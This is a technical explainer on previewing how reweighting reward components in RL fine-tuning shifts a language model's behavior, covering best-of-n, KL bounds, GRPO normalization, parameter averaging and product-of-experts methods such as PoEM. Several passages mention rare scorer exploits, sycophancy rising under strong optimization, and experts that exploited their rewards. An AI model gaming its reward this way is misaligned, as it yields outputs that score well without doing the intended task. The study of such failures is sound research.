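The number of samples per prompt matters more than the total. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used reweighting as a stand-in for reinforcement learning and drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts. The groups saved during training are far smaller. A weighted average can't exceed the best score in its group, and the best of eight normally distributed scores averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, reweighting groups of eight therefore could not predict more than about 170 extra tokens, however many groups the developer had saved. The covariance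 has no such limit, so small groups are better suited to forecasting small changes.

Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy with divergence $K$ from its starting point can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which provides a check on forecasts of size. The inequality behind the proof applies to any normally distributed score, whatever reward the policy trained on. In the example, the increase of 0.5 produces a divergence of $s^2/2$, or 3.125, so length could grow by at most 200 × 2.5 = 500 tokens. The forecast of 300 is 0.6 of that limit because the correlation is 0.6. A developer who knows roughly how far a run will move the policy can rule out shifts above this limit, even in behaviors whose covariance with the reward is unknown.

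### Reranking responses as a cheap preview

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. To preview a new weighting, a developer can draw responses from the reference model, pick the winner for each prompt under the old weights and under the new ones, and compare the two sets of winners. Using the same samples for both weightings removes much of the noise from the comparison. People can also read the winners, which may reveal a side effect that nobody thought to score.

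If the samples come from a policy already trained on the old weights, ranking them by the new composite reward would count the old components twice. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, changing the weight on component $i$ by $\Delta w$ multiplies the closed-form optimal policy by $\exp(\Delta w\, r_i/\beta)$ and rescales it, so the samples should be ranked by that component's reward $r_i$ alone.

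The number of candidates controls how strong the selection is. Aouad and colleagues use the standard estimate of its divergence from the policy that wrote the samples:

$$K_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Selecting the best of 4 samples gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original model, and the best of 16 gives 1.84. Matching the worked example's 3.125 takes about 61 candidates. If the scores are normally distributed, the winners are about 280 tokens longer than average, close to the 300 that the covariance formula predicts. This estimate is slightly biased, but its standard error from the same 10,000 samples is about 13 tokens, compared with 82 for reweighting.

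Best-of-n only approximates the solution to the weighted-reward training objective, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which uses best-of-n as a baseline, describes it as an exact solution. Shapira and colleagues give the exact shift under best-of-n as $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(b, U^{n-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of the original policy's responses that score no higher than the given one, so a response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 10. Best-of-n is therefore better for predicting the direction of a change than for estimating the effect of a particular increase in weight.

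### Abrupt switches and the limits of weighted sums

A small change in weight can have almost no effect or a huge one, depending on β. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in three ways, which the reference model considers equally likely. The first response scores 1 on component A and 0 on component B, the second scores 0.45 on both, and the third scores 0 on A and 1 on B. With weights of $1-w$ on A and $w$ on B, the totals are $1-w$, 0.45 and $w$. The odds of the third response against the first are $\exp((2w-1)/\beta)$.

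| β | w | Scores (1, 0) | Scores (0.45, 0.45) | Scores (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 35.8% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 33.1% | 31.1% | 35.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 98.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.8% | 0.1% | 98.1% |

At β = 0.5, moving $w$ from 0.48 to 0.52 shifts the odds from 0.92 to 1.08, which few users would notice. At β = 0.01, the same change shifts them from about 1:55 to 55:1. At that β, a sweep in steps of 0.1 would show no visible change up to 0.4 or after 0.6, because the whole transition happens between those values.

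The covariance formula greatly underestimates the switch. With the covariance measured at $w$ = 0.48 and β = 0.01, it predicts that the third option's share will grow by 14 percentage points, but the actual increase is 96 points. Reweighting gives the right answer if the samples include the third option. A set of 10,000 responses would contain about 180 examples of it, but a set of 100 would have a 16 percent chance of containing none.

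Sudden concentration of this kind can come from the objective rather than from a fault in the training algorithm. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with weak regularization, the policy that maximizes the objective tends to put most of its probability on a few responses.

The middle option never has the highest total, because either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5. This is a standard limit in multi-objective optimization. If each option is plotted as a point, with one component on each axis, only options on the outer convex edge can maximize a weighted sum. No choice of weights gives the highest total to a compromise that lies inside the line between two extremes. Zhou and colleagues use the same weights, $1-w$ and $w$, to train a series of models that balance harmlessness against helpfulness. The models' average scores trace the Pareto front,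 but the models may achieve those averages by mixing extremes.

That is a problem if the developer prefers the middle option. A policy that picks the first and third options equally often averages 0.5 on both components, which is higher than the middle option's 0.45. But each user gets only one response. If the components are helpfulness and safety, half of the users get a helpful but unsafe answer, and the other half get a safe but unhelpful one. To favor the middle option, the developer needs a different reward, such as the lower of the two scores, which is 0.45 for the middle option and 0 for the others.

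### Runs that never reach the optimum

With published values of β, the formula predicts enormous shifts. At the 0.04 used for DeepSeekMath, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. At DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, the factor is $e^{1000}$. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* concludes that at 0.04, which was then the default in the TRL library, the final policy may reflect little besides the reward. Training runs are unlikely to last long enough to produce shifts this large, so in practice the length of the run limits the shift more than the penalty does.

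Without a KL penalty, β is zero and the formula has no finite answer. At the optimum, only the responses with the highest reward keep any probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to concentrate probability this way, and that a KL penalty merely opposes that pressure. The paper finds that, under idealized training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly.

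That result suggests using the formula with an effective β. If every step multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta R)$, where η is the step size, and then rescales, $T$ steps produce the same policy as a finished run with β = 1/(ηT), so the effective β halves when training lasts twice as long. A developer can estimate it from an earlier run. Suppose the covariance between length and the composite reward was 50 before training, and the run made responses 100 tokens longer. The effective β is then about 50/100 = 0.5. For the component in the worked example, raising the weight by 0.05 would add 60 × 0.05/0.5 = 6 tokens, not 30. The developer can test the formula by repeating the calculation for other behaviors. If length gives an effective β of 0.5 and accuracy gives 5, the formula doesn't describe the run.

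The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each symbol by looking only at the previous one, to produce valid outputs. Across eight random starting models at β = 0.02, 99.6 percent of outputs became valid, but the models settled on a narrow set of them. They ended at an average total variation distance of 0.70 from the ideal policy, where 0 means identical policies and 1 means policies with no outputs in common. Other bigram models could get as close as 0.36. The formula would have correctly predicted validity but not which valid outputs appeared. The error may be smaller for language models, which are far more flexible than bigram models.

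### Normalization that discards scale

GRPO divides the composite reward by its standard deviation σ, which changes the formula. According to *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), each GRPO update without clipping aims, for very large groups, at the policy

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Raising a weight now has two effects. It favors responses that score well on the component, but it also changes σ and so rescales every advantage. If the sampled responses stay the same, calculus gives the combined rate of change as

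$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b, r_i) - \mathrm{Cov}(b, A)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, A)}{\beta\,\sigma}$$

If the advantage in the worked example has a correlation of 0.8 with the component and 0.5 with length, the second term is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. Subtracting it from 60 leaves 20, so two-thirds of the expected effect disappears. With only one component, the two terms are equal, so raising its weight does nothing.

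Even this version is approximate. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* finds that the policy GRPO settles on isn't an exponential reweighting, because GRPO's penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The standard formula holds again if the penalty is the ordinary KL divergence and the rewards are centered but not divided by σ.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) observed the loss of scale in *PoEM*, which uses the closed-form optimum to combine already trained policies. Their GRPO-trained models ended up about equally far from the reference model whichever reward they were trained on. For such recipes, the covariances are a better guide to the direction of a shift than to its size.

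Sometimes even the direction of a shift seems not to depend on the weights. In the experiments described earlier, *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* found a drift toward simpler process models under weightings intended to have the opposite effect. The covariances could explain this if simpler process models scored higher on most of the reward components, since almost any set of positive weights would then favor simplicity. A developer could check for this before training by scoring the starting model's outputs for simplicity.

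### Responses that the samples miss

Suppose one response in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets 3 points more than any other. Raising the component's weight by 0.5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of such a response by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so these responses would make up 97 percent of the new policy's output. A set of 10,000 samples has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, and then neither the covariance nor the effective sample size would look unusual. A training run that draws hundreds of thousands of responses would probably sample one.

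The gap in average scores predicts the direction of a shift only when the change is small enough. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few extremely high-scoring sycophantic responses can make sycophancy rise even if responses that agree with the user score lower on average.

Kwa and colleagues studied the extreme case of a heavy-tailed reward, where very high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence close to zero, because it needs to produce the extreme responses only a tiny fraction of the time. The KL penalty no longer limits the shift, and the sum that defines $Z$ is infinite. This cannot happen when the reward has a fixed maximum, as with pass/fail checks.

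Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that Starling scored highly, to find ones that sampling could not reach. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model gave it a probability of roughly $e^{-1340}$. At β = 0.04, the extra score would multiply its odds by only about $e^{48}$, far too little to make it appear.

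## Previewing a new weighting from models already trained

With saved samples, a developer can make forecasts only about responses that the current policy already writes. Single-reward experts can make it possible to forecast other responses too. Each expert is a copy of the reference model trained on one reward component, such as correctness or brevity. Combining a correctness expert with a brevity expert gives a model that writes its own responses, which the developer can score or read. If the combination works, the combined model behaves like a policy trained on both rewards.

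The experts require one training run per component, but after that a developer can try any number of weightings without further training. Someone with seven components and only one new weighting to test would save money by training on that weighting directly.

### Averaging the experts' parameters

The cheapest way to combine experts is to average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, did this in three steps. They trained one expert per reward, all from the same pretrained model. They then averaged the parameters,

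$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of expert $i$, and the mixing coefficients $\lambda_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They tried a range of coefficients and kept the ones that scored best on validation examples. Finally, they used the averaged network like any other model, so writing a response cost no more than with a single expert.

A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks could easily be useless. Rame and colleagues therefore stated two working hypotheses and tested them. One is that the averaged network scores at least as high on every reward as the average of the experts' scores:

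$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

where $R_k$ is the average of reward $k$. If one expert averages 0.8 on correctness and another 0.4, an equal blend should average at least 0.6. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. The other hypothesis is that the averaged networks form the Pareto front, so that no network the same training procedure could reach beats them on one reward without losing on another. Both hypotheses depend on the experts staying close to one another, which a shared pretrained starting point encourages. The paper proves that they approximately hold in a simplified setting where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters.

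The simplest way to preview a weighting is to scale the reward weights to add up to 1 and use them as the mixing coefficients. In a test on image captions, with two rewards that measured overlap with human-written captions, this rule came close to the best score of any blend.

Rame and colleagues also compared blends with retraining. They trained the language model LLaMA-7B to summarize texts, once with a reward model for completeness and once with a reward model for factual accuracy. They then compared blends of these two models with further models trained on a series of weightings of the two rewards. The measure was hypervolume, defined here as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the blends had a hypervolume of 0.367, about 8 percent worse than the retrained models' 0.340. On Reddit posts, the blends did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186.

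### Attainable trade-offs and predicted ones

The hypervolume compares entire fronts. It shows which trade-offs a developer can attain by averaging, but not whether a particular blend scores the same as a model trained with those weights. Suppose that retraining with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives average scores of 0.8 and 0.3, while the blend with those coefficients scores 0.6 and 0.55. Both points can lie on the same front, and the blended and retrained fronts can have equal hypervolumes. But as a forecast of the training run, the blend is 0.2 too low on the first reward and 0.25 too high on the second.

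A preview can also overestimate how well the retrained model will perform. On the Reddit posts, the blends had a slightly better front than retraining did, and they also had a better front in an image generation experiment. That helps someone who wants to deploy the blend, but it makes the blend a less accurate preview of the training run. The caption test doesn't show how accurate the previews are, because it measured how high the blends scored and not whether they behaved like the retrained models.

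### Where averaging falls short

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging the experts' parameters is not guaranteed to give the best policy for the weighted reward. The paper constructs cases with the usual KL penalty in which no average does. Even when some average does, its coefficients may differ from the reward weights.

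Averaging the parameters of experts that behave alike may not produce a model that behaves like them. Attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another, provides an example. It multiplies two quantities, called a query and a key, which the network computes with separate parameters. If the query and key are 2 and 3 in one expert and −2 and −3 in another, the product is 6 in both, and the experts behave identically. Averaging their parameters makes the query and key both 0, so the product is 0. Experts with the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much. The problem disappears if the experts differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging parameters is then the same as averaging logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities for the next token.

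Shi and colleagues tested an equal weighting of three experts, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Combining the experts' output probabilities gave a 12.8 percent higher overall reward than averaging their parameters.

Hamidieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging got worse as the number of models grew, and their own measurements suggest a reason. Training on different rewards changed the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. The average of $k$ perpendicular changes of equal size is $1/\sqrt{k}$ as large as each one, so a blend of 16 experts would be a quarter as far from the reference model as a single expert.

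### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

The alternative is to leave the parameters alone and combine the probabilities that the experts assign to responses. This is exact if every expert is the ideal policy for its reward. According to the closed-form optimum, the ideal expert for component $i$ satisfies

$$\frac{r_i(y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log Z_i$$

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy under the weighted sum gives

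$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_i}$$

The constants $Z_i$ are the same for every response to a prompt, so they cancel when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. The resulting formula contains neither the rewards nor β. It assumes that all experts share a reference model and a value of β, but a different β is easy to correct for. If one expert was trained with twice the β, its log-ratios are half as large, so doubling its exponent compensates.

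In the example of four answers to a mathematics problem, the reference model again gives each answer a probability of one quarter, and β is 0.5. The correctness expert makes each right answer more probable, and the brevity expert makes each short answer more probable.

| Answer | Correctness expert | Brevity expert | Product, brevity weight 0.5 | Product, brevity weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 44.0% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 1.6% |
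| Right, short | 44.0% | 44.0% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| Wrong, short | 6.0% | 44.0% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| Wrong, long | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The last two columns are the same as the best policies calculated earlier directly from the rewards.

The models in the product don't have to be single-reward experts. Suppose a developer has already trained one model with a brevity weight of 0.5 and another with a weight of 2, both with a correctness weight of 1. Since 1 is two-thirds of the way from 2 down to 0.5, the ideal policy for a brevity weight of 1 is

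$$\pi_{1} \;\propto\; \pi_{0.5}^{\,2/3}\;\pi_{2}^{\,1/3}$$

For the short correct answer, this gives 77.6 percent, the same as calculating it from the rewards. In theory, two earlier runs are therefore enough to preview every weighting between them. Previewing a weighting outside that range is riskier. For example, a brevity weight of 3 needs exponents of −2/3 and 5/3, which magnify any errors in the two models.

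### Realignment and multi-objective decoding

Two methods from 2024 already used this product. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, applied it to the strength of the KL penalty. Given a reference model and one model trained with penalty β, the ideal policy for a penalty of β/λ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

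The method adds λ times the trained model's logits to 1 − λ times the reference model's. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 previews training with half the penalty β. Since halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward weight, the method also previews a change in the overall scale of the reward.

Liu, Guo and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the response gives instructions, at λ = 1 it advises against the idea, and at λ = 10 it still objects but starts to lose coherence. The method runs two models for every token, which doubles the time and memory. The researchers found that a realigned model behaves much like one retrained with the corresponding penalty, so they suggest using realignment to find promising penalties and retraining only with those. They also tried mixing parameters instead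 of logits, which took less compute but performed worse.

Multi-objective decoding, a method from Shi and colleagues, combines several expert models by picking, at each step, the token with the highest weighted product of their probabilities. The weights add up to 1, so the reference model drops out of the product. With Llama 2 experts trained for the quality and faithfulness of summaries, the method's Pareto front was generally better than those of parameter averaging and retraining. It did worse than retraining for harmlessness and humor, and slightly worse than the retraining method of Zhou and colleagues in a safety test. As a forecast of retraining, it would have been too optimistic for summaries and too pessimistic in the other two cases.

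The product also allows negative weights, which favor low scores. Shi and colleagues moved the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness in four steps from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Averaging the models' parameters at the last weighting produced only one repeated word. With ideal policies, the helpfulness score minus the harmlessness score could never fall along this path, for the same reason that raising one weight can't lower that component's score. The difference rose from 15.5 to 22.5 over the first three steps but fell to 22.4 in the fourth, which is weak evidence that the approximation gets worse far from the original experts.

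A combined model can perform worse or better than every model in it. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues combined a coding model that scored 41.7 on coding with two general chat models that scored 26.2 and 27.4. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0, lower than all three, but with three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, it scored 45.1, higher than all three. The models differed in size and training method, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict a combination's behavior by interpolating between the experts' scores.

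### Choosing one token at a time

The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. All these methods therefore apply the product to each token and rescale the probabilities at each step. The result differs from the formula's when the experts' probabilities differ more for some continuations than for others.

Suppose two experts each have an exponent of one half, and both are equally likely to start a response with "Yes" or "No". After "Yes", both give two continuations equal probability. After "No", one expert gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. The product is 0.25 for each response that starts with "Yes" and $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.05}$ = 0.15 for each one that starts with "No". After rescaling, 62.5 percent of responses should start with "Yes". The token-by-token method produces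 only 50 percent, because the first token's probabilities don't reflect the experts' disagreement after "No".

Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much this matters for three combined rewards, each at two strengths. They sampled responses of up to 96 tokens with the token-by-token method and reweighted them to estimate the exact product. The KL divergence between the two versions ranged from 0.6 to 2.7, but the average reward differed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The token-by-token version was closer to the policy that training produced in all six comparisons. The approximation therefore wasn't what limited the forecasts there, though the differences can build up more over longer responses.

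### How PoEM finds the exponents

When only the weights change, the exponents are the weights. PoEM, the method of Hamidieh and colleagues, can also estimate the exponents from scored samples. This helps when nobody has the reward code behind the existing models, or when the new reward isn't a known mixture of the old ones.

The estimate starts with a calibration set of prompts, each with several responses from the reference model. If the experts have moved far from the reference model, the responses can come from the experts instead. The developer scores every response with the new reward and computes a log-ratio for each expert:

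$$\phi_k(y) = \log \pi_k(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

A positive log-ratio means that training made the response more probable. Apart from a constant for each prompt, $\beta\phi_k$ is the reward for which expert $k$ would be the ideal policy, whatever reward it actually trained on. Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios removes the constant. A regression then finds the exponents $\alpha_k$ that best predict the centered scores $\tilde r$ from the centered log-ratios $\tilde\phi$:

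$$\min_\alpha \;\sum_j \Big(\tilde r_j - \beta \sum_k \alpha_k \tilde\phi_{kj}\Big)^2 + c \sum_k \alpha_k^2$$

where $j$ runs over responses. The last term, with a small coefficient $c$, discourages extreme exponents when several experts resemble one another. The regression can partly correct for experts that fell short of the ideal. If an expert's log-ratios are all half as large as they should be, the best-fitting exponent is twice as large.

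About 100 prompts with four responses each were enough for almost the same exponents as the full set of 323 prompts. With 25 prompts, the combined model recovered noticeably less of the reward gain. Having several responses per prompt also mattered. For experts trained with GRPO, using 320 prompts with one response each, which rules out centering within prompts, gave exponents with little similarity to those from the full set.

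The same regression produces a coverage score, which estimates whether the experts can represent the new reward at all. Using calibration responses left out of the fit, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \big(\tilde r_j - \beta \sum_k \alpha_k \tilde\phi_{kj}\big)^2}{\sum_j \tilde r_j^{\,2}}$$

A score of 1 means the experts' log-ratios predict the reward perfectly, and a score of 0 means they do no better than predicting the same reward for all responses to a prompt.

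The last setting is the composition strength γ, which multiplies the experts' combined contribution:

$$\log \pi(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t) + \gamma \sum_k \alpha_k\,\phi_k(y_t) + \text{constant}$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, given the text so far. Some training methods need this correction because they discard the reward's scale, as GRPO does. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does too, because it trains on fixed pairs of responses and uses only which response in a pair is better. A model trained on a mixture with either method moves about as far from the reference model as a single expert does. A weighted average of log-ratios moves less, because the experts partly cancel one another. With four uncorrelated experts of equal size and weights of 0.25, the average is only half as large as each expert's log-ratio, so γ should be 2. PoEM computes this correction from the experts'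 log-ratios, without a run on the new reward. Without it, the forecasts for GRPO and DPO experts were too weak once a mixture had more than two rewards.

### Tests against training runs

Hamidieh and colleagues compared PoEM's previews with models trained on the same weightings, a comparison the hypervolumes don't include. For the competition problems in the MATH dataset, they trained one expert on correctness and another on response length, then trained three models on different mixtures of the two rewards. PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of each of these three models in accuracy and within 15 tokens in average length. The best single expert was off by up to 10 points in accuracy and up to 88 tokens in length.

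A second test used tool calling, with one expert trained for correct calls and the other for short reasoning. At a brevity weight of 0.25, the trained model and PoEM reasoned at similar length. At higher weights, both reasoned much more briefly, and their calls were about as correct as before. PoEM therefore predicted how a higher brevity weight would affect both reasoning length and correctness, which is close to what a developer would want to know before raising it.

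The larger tests covered 75 mixtures. Two sets of 20 experts, one trained with GRPO and the other with DPO, used simple text measures such as readability, vocabulary diversity and sentence length as rewards. The remaining experts were trained on reward models with PPO. In the table, the error is the difference between the preview's reward gain and the trained model's, divided by the trained model's gain. The relative divergence is the KL divergence from the trained model to the preview, divided by the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model. A value below 1 means the preview is closer to the trained model than the reference model is. All figures except those in the last column are medians.

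| Experts | Mixtures | Error, fitted exponents | Error, known weights | Error, second training run | Relative divergence, known weights | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text measures, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 text measures, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | not run | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
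| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | not run | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The second training run used the same reward with a different random seed, so its error shows how much the result varies by chance, which no forecast could predict. It covered only nine of the GRPO mixtures and six of the DPO ones. On the nine GRPO mixtures, PoEM's median error was also 0.12, although the second run was closer on six.

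For the GRPO experts, these errors are weaker evidence for PoEM than they seem, because using only the expert with the largest weight predicted the reward gain about as well. Some of the mixtures gave more than 80 percent of the weight to one reward, which makes a single expert more likely to predict well. The MATH results are stronger evidence because no single expert matched both accuracy and length.

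In the GRPO tests, Hamidieh and colleagues also retrained six of the mixtures with GDPO's per-component normalization. The reward gain differed from the original run's by 0.09, no more than a new random seed typically changed it. This small difference is consistent with the algebra of normalization, because the researchers had put the rewards on a common scale before mixing them. The result is weak evidence about rewards with very unequal spreads.

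With DPO experts, PoEM predicted the reward but not the behavior. Its previews came about as close to the trained models' reward gains as with GRPO experts, but more than half of them were further from the trained models than the reference model was. Part of this mismatch comes from noise in training. A second DPO run diverged from the first by 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the reference model, so even repeating the run barely reproduced the policy. A forecaster who checked only the reward would have missed the failure, because different policies can reach the same score and may differ in the habits the developer cares about.

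### Rewards that aren't mixtures

Adding a reward component, unlike changing weights, usually produces a reward that isn't a mixture of the old components. PoEM may still work, because policies trained on different rewards tend to change in similar ways. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how many independent directions the 20 GRPO experts' log-ratios covered, counting directions with more variance more heavily, and found about half as many as the rewards covered. Policies for quite different rewards can therefore share side effects, which might also help explain why the process models mentioned earlier became simpler under several different weightings.

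To test predictions for new rewards, the researchers left out one expert at a time and predicted it from the others. They called a reward covered if its coverage score was above 0.3. For the ten experts trained on assorted reward models, they used a variant of the score, chosen in advance, that ignores average differences between the experts' responses. All ten scores were below 0.3, so they split the group at the median score. The table gives median results.

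| Experts | Covered? | Share of reward gain recovered | Relative divergence | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text measures, GRPO | Yes | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| 20 text measures, GRPO | No | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| 20 text measures, DPO | Yes | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| 20 text measures, DPO | No | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| 10 reward models, PPO | Yes | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
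| 10 reward models, PPO | No | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

Hamidieh and colleagues count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half of the reward gain and also ends up no closer to the trained policy than the reference model is. By that standard, 3 of the 23 covered predictions failed, compared with 15 of the 27 others. All three failures among the covered predictions involved DPO experts. The score is useful for deciding which previews to discard, but covered predictions were still inaccurate, typically missing 30 to 45 percent of the gain. The researchers chose the 0.3 threshold after an earlier trial with the same experts, so it may work less well on new ones.

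A preview can work even when the score is low. In the group of four reward models, every left-out reward scored below 0.12, yet PoEM recovered between 56 and 83 percent of the gain because the reward models largely agreed. A stronger composition can't make up for missing experts. On the GRPO experts, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 increased the median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for covered rewards, but only to 0.26 for the others.

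Sometimes a good combination exists but the regression can't find it. For one expert, trained on a small open reward model, the other nine experts' log-ratios explained 82 percent of the variance in its log-ratio, so a combination of them could have come close to it. But they explained only 16 percent of the variance in its reward, and the reward is all a forecaster has before training. PoEM recovered 43 percent of that expert's gain. In an experiment with 13 image-generation experts, combinations of twelve recovered 67 percent of the remaining expert's gain on average, but the researchers fitted them to that expert's own outputs, so the result isn't a forecast.

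The best result for a new reward came from closely related experts. The researchers used five experts, trained on smaller reward models of the same family, to predict the result of training on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. PoEM matched the reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. With nine experts from other families, it recovered 60 percent of the gain, less than the 70 percent from best-of-16 sampling with the large reward model. A developer could use this approach when a reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate, since PoEM uses it only on the calibration set. But the evidence comes from a single target, and adding more experts didn't help. A pool of all 14 recovered 88 percent of the gain, less than its best member recovered alone.

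### Conditions outside the tests

Almost all of the language experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the tool-calling test used one with 1.7 billion. The experts were adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a fixed model. The GRPO runs on text measures lasted only 28 steps, which keeps policies near the reference model, where combining them is easiest. Long runs on large models might move policies too far for the product to describe them.

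The experts in each group also shared a reference model and a training recipe, including the strength of the KL penalty, and the experiments changed the reward but not the training prompts. A company's old models often differ in all of these ways. Many current recipes have no KL penalty, so the closed form behind the product doesn't apply to them. A developer with several comparable runs could repeat the leave-one-out test on them, predicting each run from the others, before relying on a preview of a new run.

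A developer would most want to preview unintended effects, but Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether PoEM predicts them. Rare exploits are a particular problem. They prove that if the experts' combined log-ratios, multiplied by β, match the new reward to within ε on every response, up to a constant for each prompt, then the exact product diverges from the ideal policy by at most 2ε/β, which is 1 when ε = 0.02 and β = 0.04. But this condition must hold for every possible response, while the coverage score is an average over a few hundred prompts. A rare exploit like the one in the earlier example would break the guarantee and almost certainly leave the coverage score unchanged.

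An expert trained on a single reward can also learn exploits that a combined run would avoid, because no other component restrains it. In the experiments, the harmlessness expert exploited its reward in the full training run, as did one of the experts trained on the assorted reward models, so the researchers used checkpoints from step 100 instead. They also screened the candidates for the assorted group and excluded any whose responses had become much worse or repetitive. The exclusions gave PoEM sound experts to combine, but they also removed the kind of failure a developer would hope to catch with a preview.

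## Allowing for the reward the model learns first

The closed-form optimum describes a policy trained to convergence, but developers usually stop training after a few hundred steps. By then, a model may have raised one reward to its maximum and made little progress on another. A forecast for a real run therefore depends on which reward the model learns first.

### The easier reward rises first

Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on competition mathematics with two equally weighted rewards. A response scored 1 for correctness if its final answer was right, and 1 for length if it had at most 4,000 tokens. The runs lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness dropped early in that period and then recovered, more fully under GDPO.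 After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again, and the model's longest responses grew sharply, even though the average length reward stayed nearly perfect.

A model sometimes first learns the reward that sounds harder. In the tool-calling runs in *SAW*, the format reward stayed near zero until correctness leveled off, around step 25 to 30, probably because correctness had a much wider range of scores.

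Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain mathematically how a mediocre response can hold up training. In the simplest version of their setting, the raw score (logit) that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)$$

so a response has to be both better than average and fairly common to rise quickly. Suppose a model gives a long wrong answer 69 percent of the time, a short wrong answer 30 percent and a short correct answer 1 percent. With weights of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity, these score 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the average is 0.165. The short wrong answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.335, or about 0.10, and the short correct answer's at 0.01 × 1.335, or about 0.013. At β = 0.1, the best policy would give the short correct answer 99.9 percent of the time, but training starts by favoring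 the short wrong one.

Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient training can stall near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. The proof covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, so it shows that a stall is possible but not how often stalls happen when training language models.

### Four weights on a length limit

Liu and colleagues tested whether a lower length weight would make a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model put correctness first. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. Before training, the model solved 55.4 percent of the problems, and 85.6 percent of its answers were over the length limit.

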